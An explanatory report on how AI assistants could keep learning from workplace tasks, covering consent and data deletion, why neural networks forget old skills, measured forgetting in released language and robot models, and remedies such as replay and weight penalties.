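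None of the four reliably shows whether the outcome was good. The accountant's entry looks the same whether or not an auditor rejects it six months later. AgentNet's human reviewers graded tasks for clear goals, diversity and complexity, but those grades don't establish that an expert would accept the result. Developers therefore pay specialists to judge work as well as to produce it. Token Runner describes doctors, lawyers and bankers who write tasks and grade a model's answers, and cites a *60 Minutes* report that typical trainers earn $20 to $200 an hour. At those rates, a developer can afford careful judgements on a selection of tasks, but hardly on all the work done at a large company.

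### Consent and confidentiality

AgentNet's participants knew what they were making, chose the tasks and could edit a recording before handing it over. Meta's employees initially had to accept the software on their work laptops or look for another job. People can feel pressure to join even an optional scheme if they suspect that a manager will notice who declines.

Workers' legal protection against monitoring depends heavily on where they work. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers, and that state laws at most require employers to inform them in broad terms. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, said European law would probably prohibit a programme like Meta's. German courts, for example, allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

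An employee's consent also doesn't cover other people whose information appears on her screen. The accountant could agree to a recording that shows her clients' bank statements, a colleague's salary and a supplier's prices, even though none of those people agreed to it. Meta kept its MCI software out of Europe, but Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged MCI could still capture emails and chats that employees outside the US sent to colleagues in the US.

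Removing names and account numbers before storage reduces the risk, but it is hard to do thoroughly in screenshots, and a few details of an unusual transaction can identify a client anyway. Some confidential details are also needed to understand the work. For example, a model cannot learn to match payments to invoices if the software blanks out every amount.

### Removing one person's data from a trained model

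Suppose the accountant leaves the firm and asks the developer to delete her recordings. Before training, the developer has to find every copy, including processed versions like the one Meta's researcher misplaced. After training, deleting the files doesn't change the model's weights, and the model may still be able to reproduce some passages word for word.

The exact remedy is to retrain the model without her data. This can take weeks or months for a large model, so no developer could do it for every deletion request. Deletion is faster if the developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, because only one of the 20 models then has to be retrained. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap when the skill depends on seeing many varied examples.

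A developer can also plan for removal by keeping one firm's material in its own unmerged adapter or in text files. But deleting those is not enough if the developer has already trained another model on the system's outputs.

The remaining option is approximate unlearning, which trains the finished model further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted material. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but like any further training, it can damage other skills. The result is also hard to verify. A model may stop repeating a client's name when asked directly but still reveal it when the question is worded differently. The only sure check would be to compare it with a model that had never trained on the data, which would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

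## Why does a neural network lose old skills when it learns new ones?

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it got them all right, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two and kept testing it on the first set. According to Robert French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth.

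People forget too, but more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task. After the same amount of training on the second list, people still remembered about half of the first list, but the network remembered almost none of it. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed the two lists, the network learned both, so it had room for all the pairs and forgot the first list because it learned the lists one after the other.

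### A network with two weights

Two weights are enough to show how this happens. Take a network that computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and both weights start at zero. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input.

Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. Both inputs are 1, so training on A raises both weights equally until each reaches 1. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 3. Its second input is 0, so training on B leaves w₂ at 1 and raises w₁ to 3. The network now solves B, but its output on A has risen from 2 to 4.

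| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), at the start | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), after training on A | 2 | 1 |
| (3, 1), after training on B | 4 | 3 |
| (3, −1), never reached | 2 | 3 |

The weights (3, −1) solve both tasks, so the order of training caused the forgetting. Training on task B does not lower w₂. If the trainer alternated between the tasks, fitting each one exactly in turn, the error on A measured after each round of B would keep halving (2, 1, 0.5 and so on), and the weights would approach (3, −1).

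The size of the damage follows from the shape of A's loss. After training on A, that loss is zero and its slope is zero too. A change Δw in the weights then raises it by

½ΔwᵀHΔw

where H, the Hessian, is a table of numbers that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Here every entry of H is 1, and the formula reduces to ½(Δw₁ + Δw₂)². Training on B changed the weights by (2, 0), so A's loss rose by ½ × 2² = 2. A direct calculation agrees: the output is 4, the target is 2, and half the squared difference is 2.

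*Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) applies the same formula to large networks, adding a term for cases where the old task's loss still has a slope. For these networks, the formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when the weights move far. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) infers from the formula that, for the same change in weights, a network forgets less if the old task's loss is flatter.

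Forgetting depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Going from (1, 1) to (3, −1) is a longer move than going to (3, 1), but it doesn't affect performance on task A because the two changes cancel. So it makes sense that KL divergence, which measures change in a model's outputs, predicts forgetting well.

When repeated changes push a weight in the same direction, the damage grows faster than the number of changes. If a third task pushed w₁ up by another 2, the output on A would be 6 and its loss would be 8, so two equal steps would have done four times the damage of one. In a real system, some later updates would partly cancel earlier ones, but a developer who retrains an assistant every week can't rely on that.

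### Shared weights and conflicting gradients

In a large network, almost every weight takes part in many tasks, as w₁ does here. French writes that McCloskey and Cohen suspected this sharing was the underlying cause of the forgetting, although it also lets a network generalise.

The two-weight network shows why the two are hard to separate. If task B had the input (1, −1) and the target 4, training on it would raise w₁ and lower w₂ by the same amount. The weights would end at (3, −1), and performance on task A would not change. Tasks interfere less when their inputs, or the network's internal representations of them, overlap less. Some early remedies therefore had each input activate only a few of the network's units. French reports that this reduced forgetting but made the networks worse at generalising to new examples. Similarly, an assistant that stored every supplier separately would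 never mix them up, but it could not use what it learned about one late biller to deal with the next.

Researchers can check for interference between two tasks during training by comparing their gradients. A task's gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Researchers multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the products. If the total is negative, a small training step on one task raises the loss on the other.

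Halfway through training on B, for example, the weights are (2, 1). The output on A is 3, one too high, and A's gradient is (1, 1). The output on B is 2, one too low, and B's gradient is (−1, 0). The dot product of the two gradients is 1 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −1, so the next training step on B makes the output on A worse.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) applies this test to large language models. The product was negative for 50% to 75% of the weights, so changing them to fit the new material raised the old loss. It was positive for the rest, but the resulting drop in the old loss was generally too small to offset the increase.

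Sometimes no setting of a network's weights can fit both the old and new tasks. Suppose the two-weight network also had to give 5 for the input (0, 1). That requires w₂ = 5, while A and B together require w₂ = −1, so no order of training could satisfy all three tasks. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in small language models trained on English and Spanish, then further on Spanish. With a penalty for changing its earlier predictions, a model that had seen 20 tokens of text per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight was close to its capacity and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

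### Erased, or out of reach?

A network that gives a wrong answer may still retain some of the knowledge it needs. In the 1980s, Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, so some trace must have survived. Later work showed that this wasn't true of all forgetting.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested the idea by training a language model on short statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then on questions and answers about the same people. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of about 62,500 steps in that run, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

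To test whether the model's weights still held the old facts, the researchers took copies of it at various points, retrained each copy on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so a copy could get them right only if its weights still held those facts. The copy taken after the first 150 steps got nearly 100% right, and the copy taken at the end of the training on new people got 96%.

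Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They think the early steps undid the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the task but left the knowledge itself mostly intact. They traced much of the change to the lowest layers, those nearest the input. Freezing these layers slowed the new learning but raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, still far below the 96% reached with the refresher.

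Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed a related explanation, summarised in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026). They suggested that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks it was just trained on. Given a supplier's letter in French, an assistant fine-tuned on bookkeeping might draft a ledger entry even though it could still translate the letter. If this is right, prompts that look unlike the fine-tuning material should bring the old skill back, and Kotha and co-authors found that they do. Sun and co-authors later restored lost behaviour by adding part of the reasoning, or even a meaningless suffix, to the prompt.

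O'Neill and colleagues then looked for traces of forgotten facts in a model with about four billion weights. They taught it twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled. When they taught each fact by repeating it in two fixed formats, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning the twentieth.

For facts on which the model got every question wrong, the researchers measured the probability it still assigned to a sentence stating the fact. Learning the fact had raised that sentence's log-probability, and a median of 69% of the rise remained at the end. About the same share of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. Both results are consistent with the model using newer facts to answer questions about older ones. But the researchers did not show that the old answers could be recovered,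 and a model can still assign a raised probability to a sentence when it can no longer use the fact in it. In a version of the experiment with more varied teaching, the model's average score on unrelated tests of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting also fell from 81.0% to 62.3%, so the damage went beyond mixing up the invented facts.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that both kinds of loss occur. They trained a network on facts, such as home towns, about two groups of invented people, A and B. The answers for group A came from one half of a list and the answers for group B from the other half. They then trained the network only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed before the network had learned the new facts, then partly recovered as it learned them, although no fact about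 group A reappeared in training. Recall then declined slowly and did not come back.

According to Palit and colleagues, the collapse happens because the network represents similar questions in similar ways. At first, all the new facts push these representations in the same direction, towards the half of the list that contains the new answers. The representations of the old facts shift too, so the network answers a question about someone in group A with a town from the wrong half. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed size, so a large shared shift leaves little of it to distinguish one person from another. Once the network has learned to tell the new people apart, the shift becomes a hindrance, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, each new fact causes small changes that affect particular old facts, and these build up. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift from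 the network's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a language model that had already been trained on ordinary text. The model partly recovered its old facts when the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen details, but not when they were about real products and their makers. The kind of product is a clue to the kind of maker, so the shared shift remained useful and training never reversed it. Even with the product facts, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts.

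So Zheng, Kotha and their co-authors were largely right about sudden losses, but slow erosion seems to be a real loss of the facts. It is less certain how far this extends beyond facts, because recalling someone's employer is a much simpler ability than translating a letter or closing the books, and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained language model.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, they trained it on 1,200 pictures and tested it on 200 new pictures of the same two kinds. Early on, it got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task, it did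 little better than a simple linear model, or worse. The tasks had not become harder, and the researchers never tested it on old ones, so forgetting could not explain the drop.

In a second experiment, the researchers taught a network to recognise 100 kinds of picture, adding five at a time and continuing to train on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. A third experiment used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated ant to walk. With the friction of the floor held constant, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, until after 20 million steps it failed every time.

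Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompanied the decline in networks like these. The weights grew larger, which can slow learning. The units became more alike, so the network had fewer distinct features to build on. Many units also went dead, meaning they output zero for every input. The gradient for a dead unit's incoming weights is also zero, so training can't revive the unit while its inputs stay the same.

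Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a step to ordinary training:

1. After each weight update, the algorithm estimates how useful each unit is. It multiplies the size of the unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average.
2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge.
3. From the rest, it occasionally picks the least useful unit and gives it fresh random incoming weights.
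4. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit has no effect on the network's output until training finds a use for it.

The method rarely replaces units. In the experiment with 100 kinds of picture, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001 per unit per step, or about one unit every 200 steps. This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in that experiment. On the ImageNet tasks, a simple penalty on large weights also worked well, but the method did better than this and the other alternatives.

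These networks were small by current standards. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. The models trained on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually learned it more slowly, but the decline started later in larger models. Smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. Neither large weights nor units that were dead or nearly inactive fully explained the decline.

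The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but this estimate is rough because the model is well beyond the sizes they tested. One accountant's corrections would amount to a tiny fraction of that, whereas Zheng and colleagues saw old answers disappear within 150 steps. So forgetting is the more urgent problem for most deployed assistants, except perhaps small models that trained on very large amounts of text before release.

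Forgetting and loss of plasticity may need separate fixes. The network that learned 100 kinds of picture lost plasticity even though it kept training on all its old material, which is the most thorough form of replay possible. Marek and colleagues also cite work showing that too much replay can hold back new learning. The two-weight network, by contrast, learned task B perfectly but forgot task A. Continual backpropagation would not have prevented this, because neither weight had stopped learning.

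It could even make some forgetting worse, because the algorithm rates a unit by its recent activity, and a unit that matters only for the accountant's December entries may look useless in June.

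## How much do today's models forget?

Published figures range from almost no forgetting to almost total forgetting. Researchers measure different things, and some continue to train their models on old material while others do not.

### Measures of forgetting

The simplest measure is a model's average accuracy over all its tasks at the end of training. A low average can mean that the model forgot its early tasks or that it never learned them well. Backward transfer separates the two. For each earlier task, researchers take the model's final score, subtract the score it had just after learning that task, and average the differences. A negative average means forgetting. Say the accountant's assistant learns three jobs in turn. Its score on matching invoices falls from 90 to 60 by the end, while its score on explaining bank charges rises from 80 to 84. Its backward transfer is (−30 + 4) / 2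 = −13.

An average can also hide changes within a single task. In this invented example, the assistant answers the same 100 bookkeeping questions before and after an update:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, but the assistant now gets 12 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 12 right that it used to get wrong. If the accountant relied on the 12 answers it lost, the new ones do little to make up for them.

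*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts lost and gained items separately and corrects for guessing. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. If each question has four options, a model that gets 20 questions wrong would have guessed about 20 / 3 = 6.7 others correctly. With a 20% error rate on the second test, about 1.3 of those would turn wrong by chance, so the corrected loss is 10.7 items instead of 12.

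Real models show the same pattern. After Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model to follow instructions, the model's corrected accuracy on Harmon and colleagues' tests rose only from 54.5% to 55.1%. But 10.8% of its answers went from right to wrong, and 11.4% went from wrong to right.

All of these measures count wrong answers, so they include knowledge that a model still has but fails to use. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then only on text that used half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other half, but they could still interpret text that followed those rules until they had trained for orders of magnitude longer. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, roughly doubles the time until a model stops using a rule, but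 quadruples the time until it stops understanding it. A test soon after an update can therefore overstate the permanent damage.

### Forgetting in released language models

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a stage of further training, on about 100 sets of questions. Most belonged to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had between 3 and 32 billion weights. The researchers call a loss below 10% of items low, 10% to 20% moderate, and anything higher high. These are their corrected results for some of the models with 7 or 8 billion weights:

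| Further training | Model | Items lost | Items gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Following instructions | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning, from a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
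| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Reasoning, large dataset of code | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning, large dataset of mathematics | OpenMath2 | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Most of these losses are far from catastrophic, but some are larger than "low" suggests. Before its instruction training, the Qwen2.5 model could answer about 58.6% of the questions, so a loss of 8.2% of all items is about one in seven of those it could answer. The losses were also uneven across categories. Llama 3.1 lost 25.3% of the items in a "culture" category, made up of questions about sport and film recommendations, and gained only 3.9%.

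Models forgot the most after large amounts of narrow training. OpenMath2 lost more than half of what the original model knew. Forgetting in these models depended on how broad the training data was, with no clear difference between SFT and RL.

Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to answer in the expected format. Coding models sometimes wrapped the answer to an ordinary question in a program, or gave a number where the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues tested models that had been trained further on code or mathematics, and forgetting looked much larger when the questions came without examples of the expected format. These errors would still annoy users, but they are easier to fix than missing knowledge.

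### Why many studies report more

Harmon and colleagues list ten earlier studies of forgetting in language models and rate seven of them as reporting a high level. Part of the conflict is about labels. One of the seven, by Yun Luo and co-authors, dates from 2023 in its first version and is history by now. It found a drop of about 10% on a broad knowledge test, which on Harmon and colleagues' own scale falls on the border between low and moderate. (A drop in the average understates the number of items lost, so the real loss was probably bigger.)

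Continual-learning studies usually fine-tune a model on one narrow task after another without returning to earlier ones. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth*, for example, Süalp (2025) fine-tuned two models on a sequence of tasks. Their specialist knowledge improved, but their reasoning and reading comprehension got worse. A company preparing a model for release, by contrast, typically trains it on a broad mixture of data, and can test the result, change the training method and try again. Harmon and colleagues could study only models that someone had thought good enough to publish, so their sample probably excludes any training method that ruined a model.

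The two kinds of study therefore describe different situations. A developer who prepares one update carefully can expect modest losses, unless the material is both plentiful and narrow. An assistant that learns from an accountant's tasks in whatever order they come up is much closer to the continual-learning experiments. Harmon and colleagues' models are a generation or more behind the strongest current ones. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the strongest models because their developers don't publish the versions from before each training stage.

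### Facts learned one after another

O'Neill and colleagues' experiment with twenty invented facts closely resembles the accountant's situation. They trained an adapter on each fact and merged it into the model before training on the next. Teaching by repetition gave the 1% score on earlier facts. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, and contrasts with what people normally believe, the score was 46%. On a second set of invented facts, the model scored 2.9% with repetition and 36.8% with varied examples.

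In the next experiment, the researchers taught the old and new facts separately. They taught a model one fact, then ten more, and tested it on the first. They repeated this with 24 different first facts.

| How the model learned the first fact | Score if the ten later facts used repetition | Score if the ten later facts used varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

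Whether the model remembered an old fact depended on how it learned the newer ones, and hardly at all on how it had learned the old one. If this holds for other material, a batch of crude lessons in June could make the assistant forget what it learned from careful lessons in January.

Variety itself may not be the cause, because training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than training on varied examples did, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for that. Most of their facts also contradicted what the model had already learned, which may make them unusually hard to keep. Still, the model did poorly for just twenty facts. On questions that required it to apply a fact or combine it with other knowledge, it got 45.6% right from its weights and 77.4% right when the researchers put the fact in its input.

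Models also forget facts learned in larger batches. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that writes new facts into a limited space within a model's weights. After four sets of 500 facts, recall of the first set had fallen to 31% of its original level. Each set used about 17.5% of the remaining space, and at that rate 90% of the total would be used within twelve sets. All four sets followed the same template, so the experiment did not test what happens when the kind of material changes.

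### Robots that take instructions

A similar disagreement exists in robotics. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, and output movements. Developers pretrain them on images and text, then on recordings of robots. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, with three small models trained largely from scratch. Pi0 and GR00T N1.5 have about 3 billion weights each, and the small models have 15 to 26 million. They used four sets of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each model learned the tasks in a set one after another from demonstrations.

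During training, the researchers replayed 1,000 recorded steps from every earlier task, or about a fifth of that task's data. They measured the average drop in success rate on each task as the model learned later ones. GR00T lost 2.7 percentage points and Pi0 gained 1.6, while the small models lost between 12.7 and 24.5. On three of the four sets, with only 100 steps replayed per task, the two large models lost 12 and 18 points and the small ones lost 46 to 52.

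The resistance to forgetting in the title depends on this replay. When Liu, Kim and colleagues trained the large models on each new task alone, the models lost 56 to 76 points. They could still recover much of what they had learned, though. Pi0 regained its best performance on a forgotten task in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small model needed 33% to 187%.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on real robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, using a related model, π0.5, which has 2.7 billion weights. People recorded 500 demonstrations for each of five one-armed tasks, such as hanging up a cup, and 300 for each of five two-armed tasks, such as folding a T-shirt. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

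| Tasks | Backward transfer without replay | Backward transfer with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Five one-armed | −81.0 | +1.5 |
| Five two-armed | −68.6 | +1.9 |

In the one-armed series without replay, the average score on the first four tasks fell from about 99 just after training to 18 at the end.

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests make these models look more resistant to forgetting than they are, and give three reasons. The simulated tasks are too similar to one another. Some may have been in the models' pretraining data, so a high score could reflect what the models had already learned. Researchers also often compute the scale for the robot's movements from all the tasks in advance, which a deployed robot could not do because it hasn't encountered the later tasks. When Zhu and colleagues let the scale vary from task to task, skills failed to carry over, while a scale fixed from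 the first task worked well.

These are good objections to the simulations, but the two studies' results differ less than the objections would lead one to expect. In both studies, the large models forgot severely without replay and almost nothing with it, although Zhu and colleagues stored a smaller share of each old task. The studies also use different measures, and Zhu and colleagues list only one random seed, so small differences between the results mean little.

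Their best evidence that variety makes forgetting harder to prevent is a series that alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks. The amount of replay that had worked before no longer protected the two-armed skills, because each one-armed task trained the model to leave the other arm idle. The researchers raised replay from 20% to 30% of training and drew on two-armed recordings twice as often. With these changes, average backward transfer over all ten tasks was −2.7.

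### Model size, pretraining and the choice of tasks

Larger models usually forget less. After instruction training, the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model forgot about 17% of the answers it had known, and the 32-billion-weight version forgot about 9%. When Liu, Kim and colleagues trained versions of Pi0 from scratch, the smallest lost 11 points and the largest gained 5. But the Qwen2.5 models trained further on code lost 6% to 8% of items at every size. Yun Luo and co-authors found more forgetting in larger models, though they tested old models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

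Size can also help a model learn new material after old. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found that small image classifiers learned a task less well if they had first trained on something else, while large ones were barely affected. Language models with up to a billion weights, however, learned English less well if the first half of their training had been code, mathematics, German or Finnish.

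McRae and Hetherington reported in 1993 that pretraining reduces forgetting in small networks. In the robot experiments, this benefit was clearest when little old data was available for replay. With plenty of replay, a Pi0 trained from scratch also forgot very little, but its success rate on new tasks was only 66%, compared with 86% and 90% for two pretrained versions. A model can forget little because it learned little, so a forgetting score is hard to interpret without a score for learning.

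Models tend to forget more when they learn longer sequences of tasks. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) reports that forgetting grew with the number of tasks, and that accuracy fell by up to 20% in a series of ten.

The evidence on how task similarity affects forgetting is mixed. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a model forgot its first task more when the last task shared fewer categories with it, and less when two similar tasks came close together. But *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no significant effect of similarity on its own. In some of its tests, forgetting was worst for the most similar and the most different tasks, and the pattern changed with the tasks' complexity.

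One likely reason for the confusion is that tasks can be similar in what the model sees or in what it should do, and these similarities have opposite effects on forgetting. If two suppliers' invoices look the same but belong in different accounts, learning to file one supplier's invoices may interfere with filing the other's more than learning French would.

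## How can old skills be protected while the weights change?

The two-weight network from the earlier example could have solved both tasks with the weights (3, −1), but training on the second task alone did not find them. Developers have four main ways to steer training towards weights like these. They can rehearse old material, penalise changes to the weights that old skills depend on, penalise changes to the model's outputs, or store the new learning in separate weights.

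### Replay from stored examples

For training that includes replay, Marek and colleagues write the total loss as

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

where L_new is the loss on the new material, L_replay is the loss on the old material, and λ sets how much the old material counts. In the two-weight network, this total is zero only at (3, −1), whatever positive value λ has. So replay finds the weights that solve both tasks.

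The developer may not need to store much old data. In experiments with robot arms, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of each old task's data that they kept. Backward transfer was −9.0 when they kept 0.2%, +0.3 with 2%, and +1.5 with 20%. The share of old examples in training mattered more. Backward transfer was −21.1 when old examples made up 5% of training, −8.8 at 10%, and +1.5 at 20%. It was higher still at 50%, but the robot learned new tasks less well.

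*In-Cell Learning*, which trains a model on sets of invented facts one after another, shows a similar trade-off. It reports that when half of each later set's training was spent replaying earlier sets, the model kept 84.8% of its recall of the first set after five more updates, compared with 19.3% without replay. But this halved the training on each later set's own facts, and the effect was worst for the second set.

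*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that replay becomes less practical as a model gains experience. If an assistant has learned 40 jobs and old material makes up 20% of its training, each job gets only 0.5% on average. The developer must then rehearse each job less or spend more on every update. The developer also needs material from every earlier stage of the model's training.

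### When to rehearse

Most replay methods rehearse at fixed intervals, such as every hundred training steps. But a step can change the weights a lot or hardly at all. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, schedule replay by how far the weights have moved:

1. During the first 24 steps on a new task, the software measures the distance that each step moves the weights. The total for these steps counts as one "day".
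2. It keeps adding up the distance. When the total reaches 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days, the model trains on old examples.
3. During each replay, a penalty pulls the weights back towards their values at the end of the previous task. The pull is stronger if recent steps have been large.

The widening gaps follow the pattern that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found in human memory in the 1880s, where forgetting is fast at first and slower later. Suppose the first 24 steps move the weights a total distance of 1.2. Replay then happens at distances of 1.2, 2.4, 4.8, 8.4 and so on. If the steps become half as large, it takes twice as many to reach the next replay. In practice, the seven-day replay came between about step 140 and step 180, depending on the task.

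On one series of 15 tasks, this schedule gave a backward transfer of −2.8, compared with −3.6 for the same amount of replay at even intervals and −7.8 for the reversed schedule. So rehearsing early matters much more than the exact spacing.

Distance alone is an imperfect guide to forgetting, as the two-weight network showed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also testing old skills directly.

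### Examples the model generates itself

Developers often don't have the old data. Meta has not published the text on which it pretrained its Llama models, for example, so a company that fine-tunes one cannot replay it. But a language model can generate text that resembles its training data. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before each round of training and use text generated by that copy in place of the old data.

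They first tried this on a tiny model with 2 million weights, which learned to add three-digit numbers, reverse their digits, sort their digits, and add them modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next, but it forgot nothing when trained with self-generated replay.

Replay also made training faster, because it let Marek and colleagues use a high learning rate with little forgetting. Without replay, they could reduce forgetting by lowering the rate, but a rate ten times lower needs about ten times as many steps. Replay reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model did. As in their experiment with English and Spanish, though, replay works only if the model has room for the new material. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task, so they don't establish how well self-generated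 replay works over dozens of updates.

The developer also has to decide which skills to rehearse. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested whether rehearsing some skills protects others. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to judge a writer's stance on an issue, then measured its accuracy on four older tasks that they had left out of the rehearsal:

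| Rehearsal during training | Average change on the four older tasks |
|---|---|
| None | −4.3 points |
| One other task | −4.0 points |
| Four other tasks, stored examples | +0.9 points |
| Four other tasks, generated examples | +1.1 points |

The model learned the new task about equally well in every case. This is encouraging for an assistant whose developer can't list all its skills, as long as the rehearsed skills are varied enough.

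In another experiment, Cho and colleagues had each model rehearse only two of the four tasks, which it chose after receiving information about the new task. The 4-billion-weight model kept 95.7% of its earlier correct answers on the tasks it didn't rehearse, compared with 92.9% when the researchers chose at random. Smaller models chose no better than chance.

Rehearsal still leaves less training for new skills if the total amount is fixed. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical questions with generated examples, the largest drop on an older task shrank from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.2 to 0.5 points. These differences are small and come from only two runs.

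Models that don't produce text need another source of examples. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026) describes training a second network to imitate past measurements, which saves storage but requires extra computation. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) instead recover old examples from the trained network. In certain simple classifiers, the final weights are approximately a weighted sum of the gradients that the training examples produce. The method starts with random noise and adjusts it until its gradients add up to the actual weights, by which point the noise resembles the old data. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) later reported large gains on data from machines at Bosch, the engineering company.

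The same procedure can be used to attack private data, and Janetzky and colleagues based theirs on research into such attacks. If a developer deletes the accountant's recordings and relies on generated replay, the model may therefore still rehearse and retain some of her clients' details.

### Penalties on changing important weights

In 2017, Kirkpatrick and co-authors proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which needs no old examples during the new training. After the model has learned the old task, the developer stores the value wᵢ* of each weight and estimates its importance Fᵢ. Training on the new task then minimises

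L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

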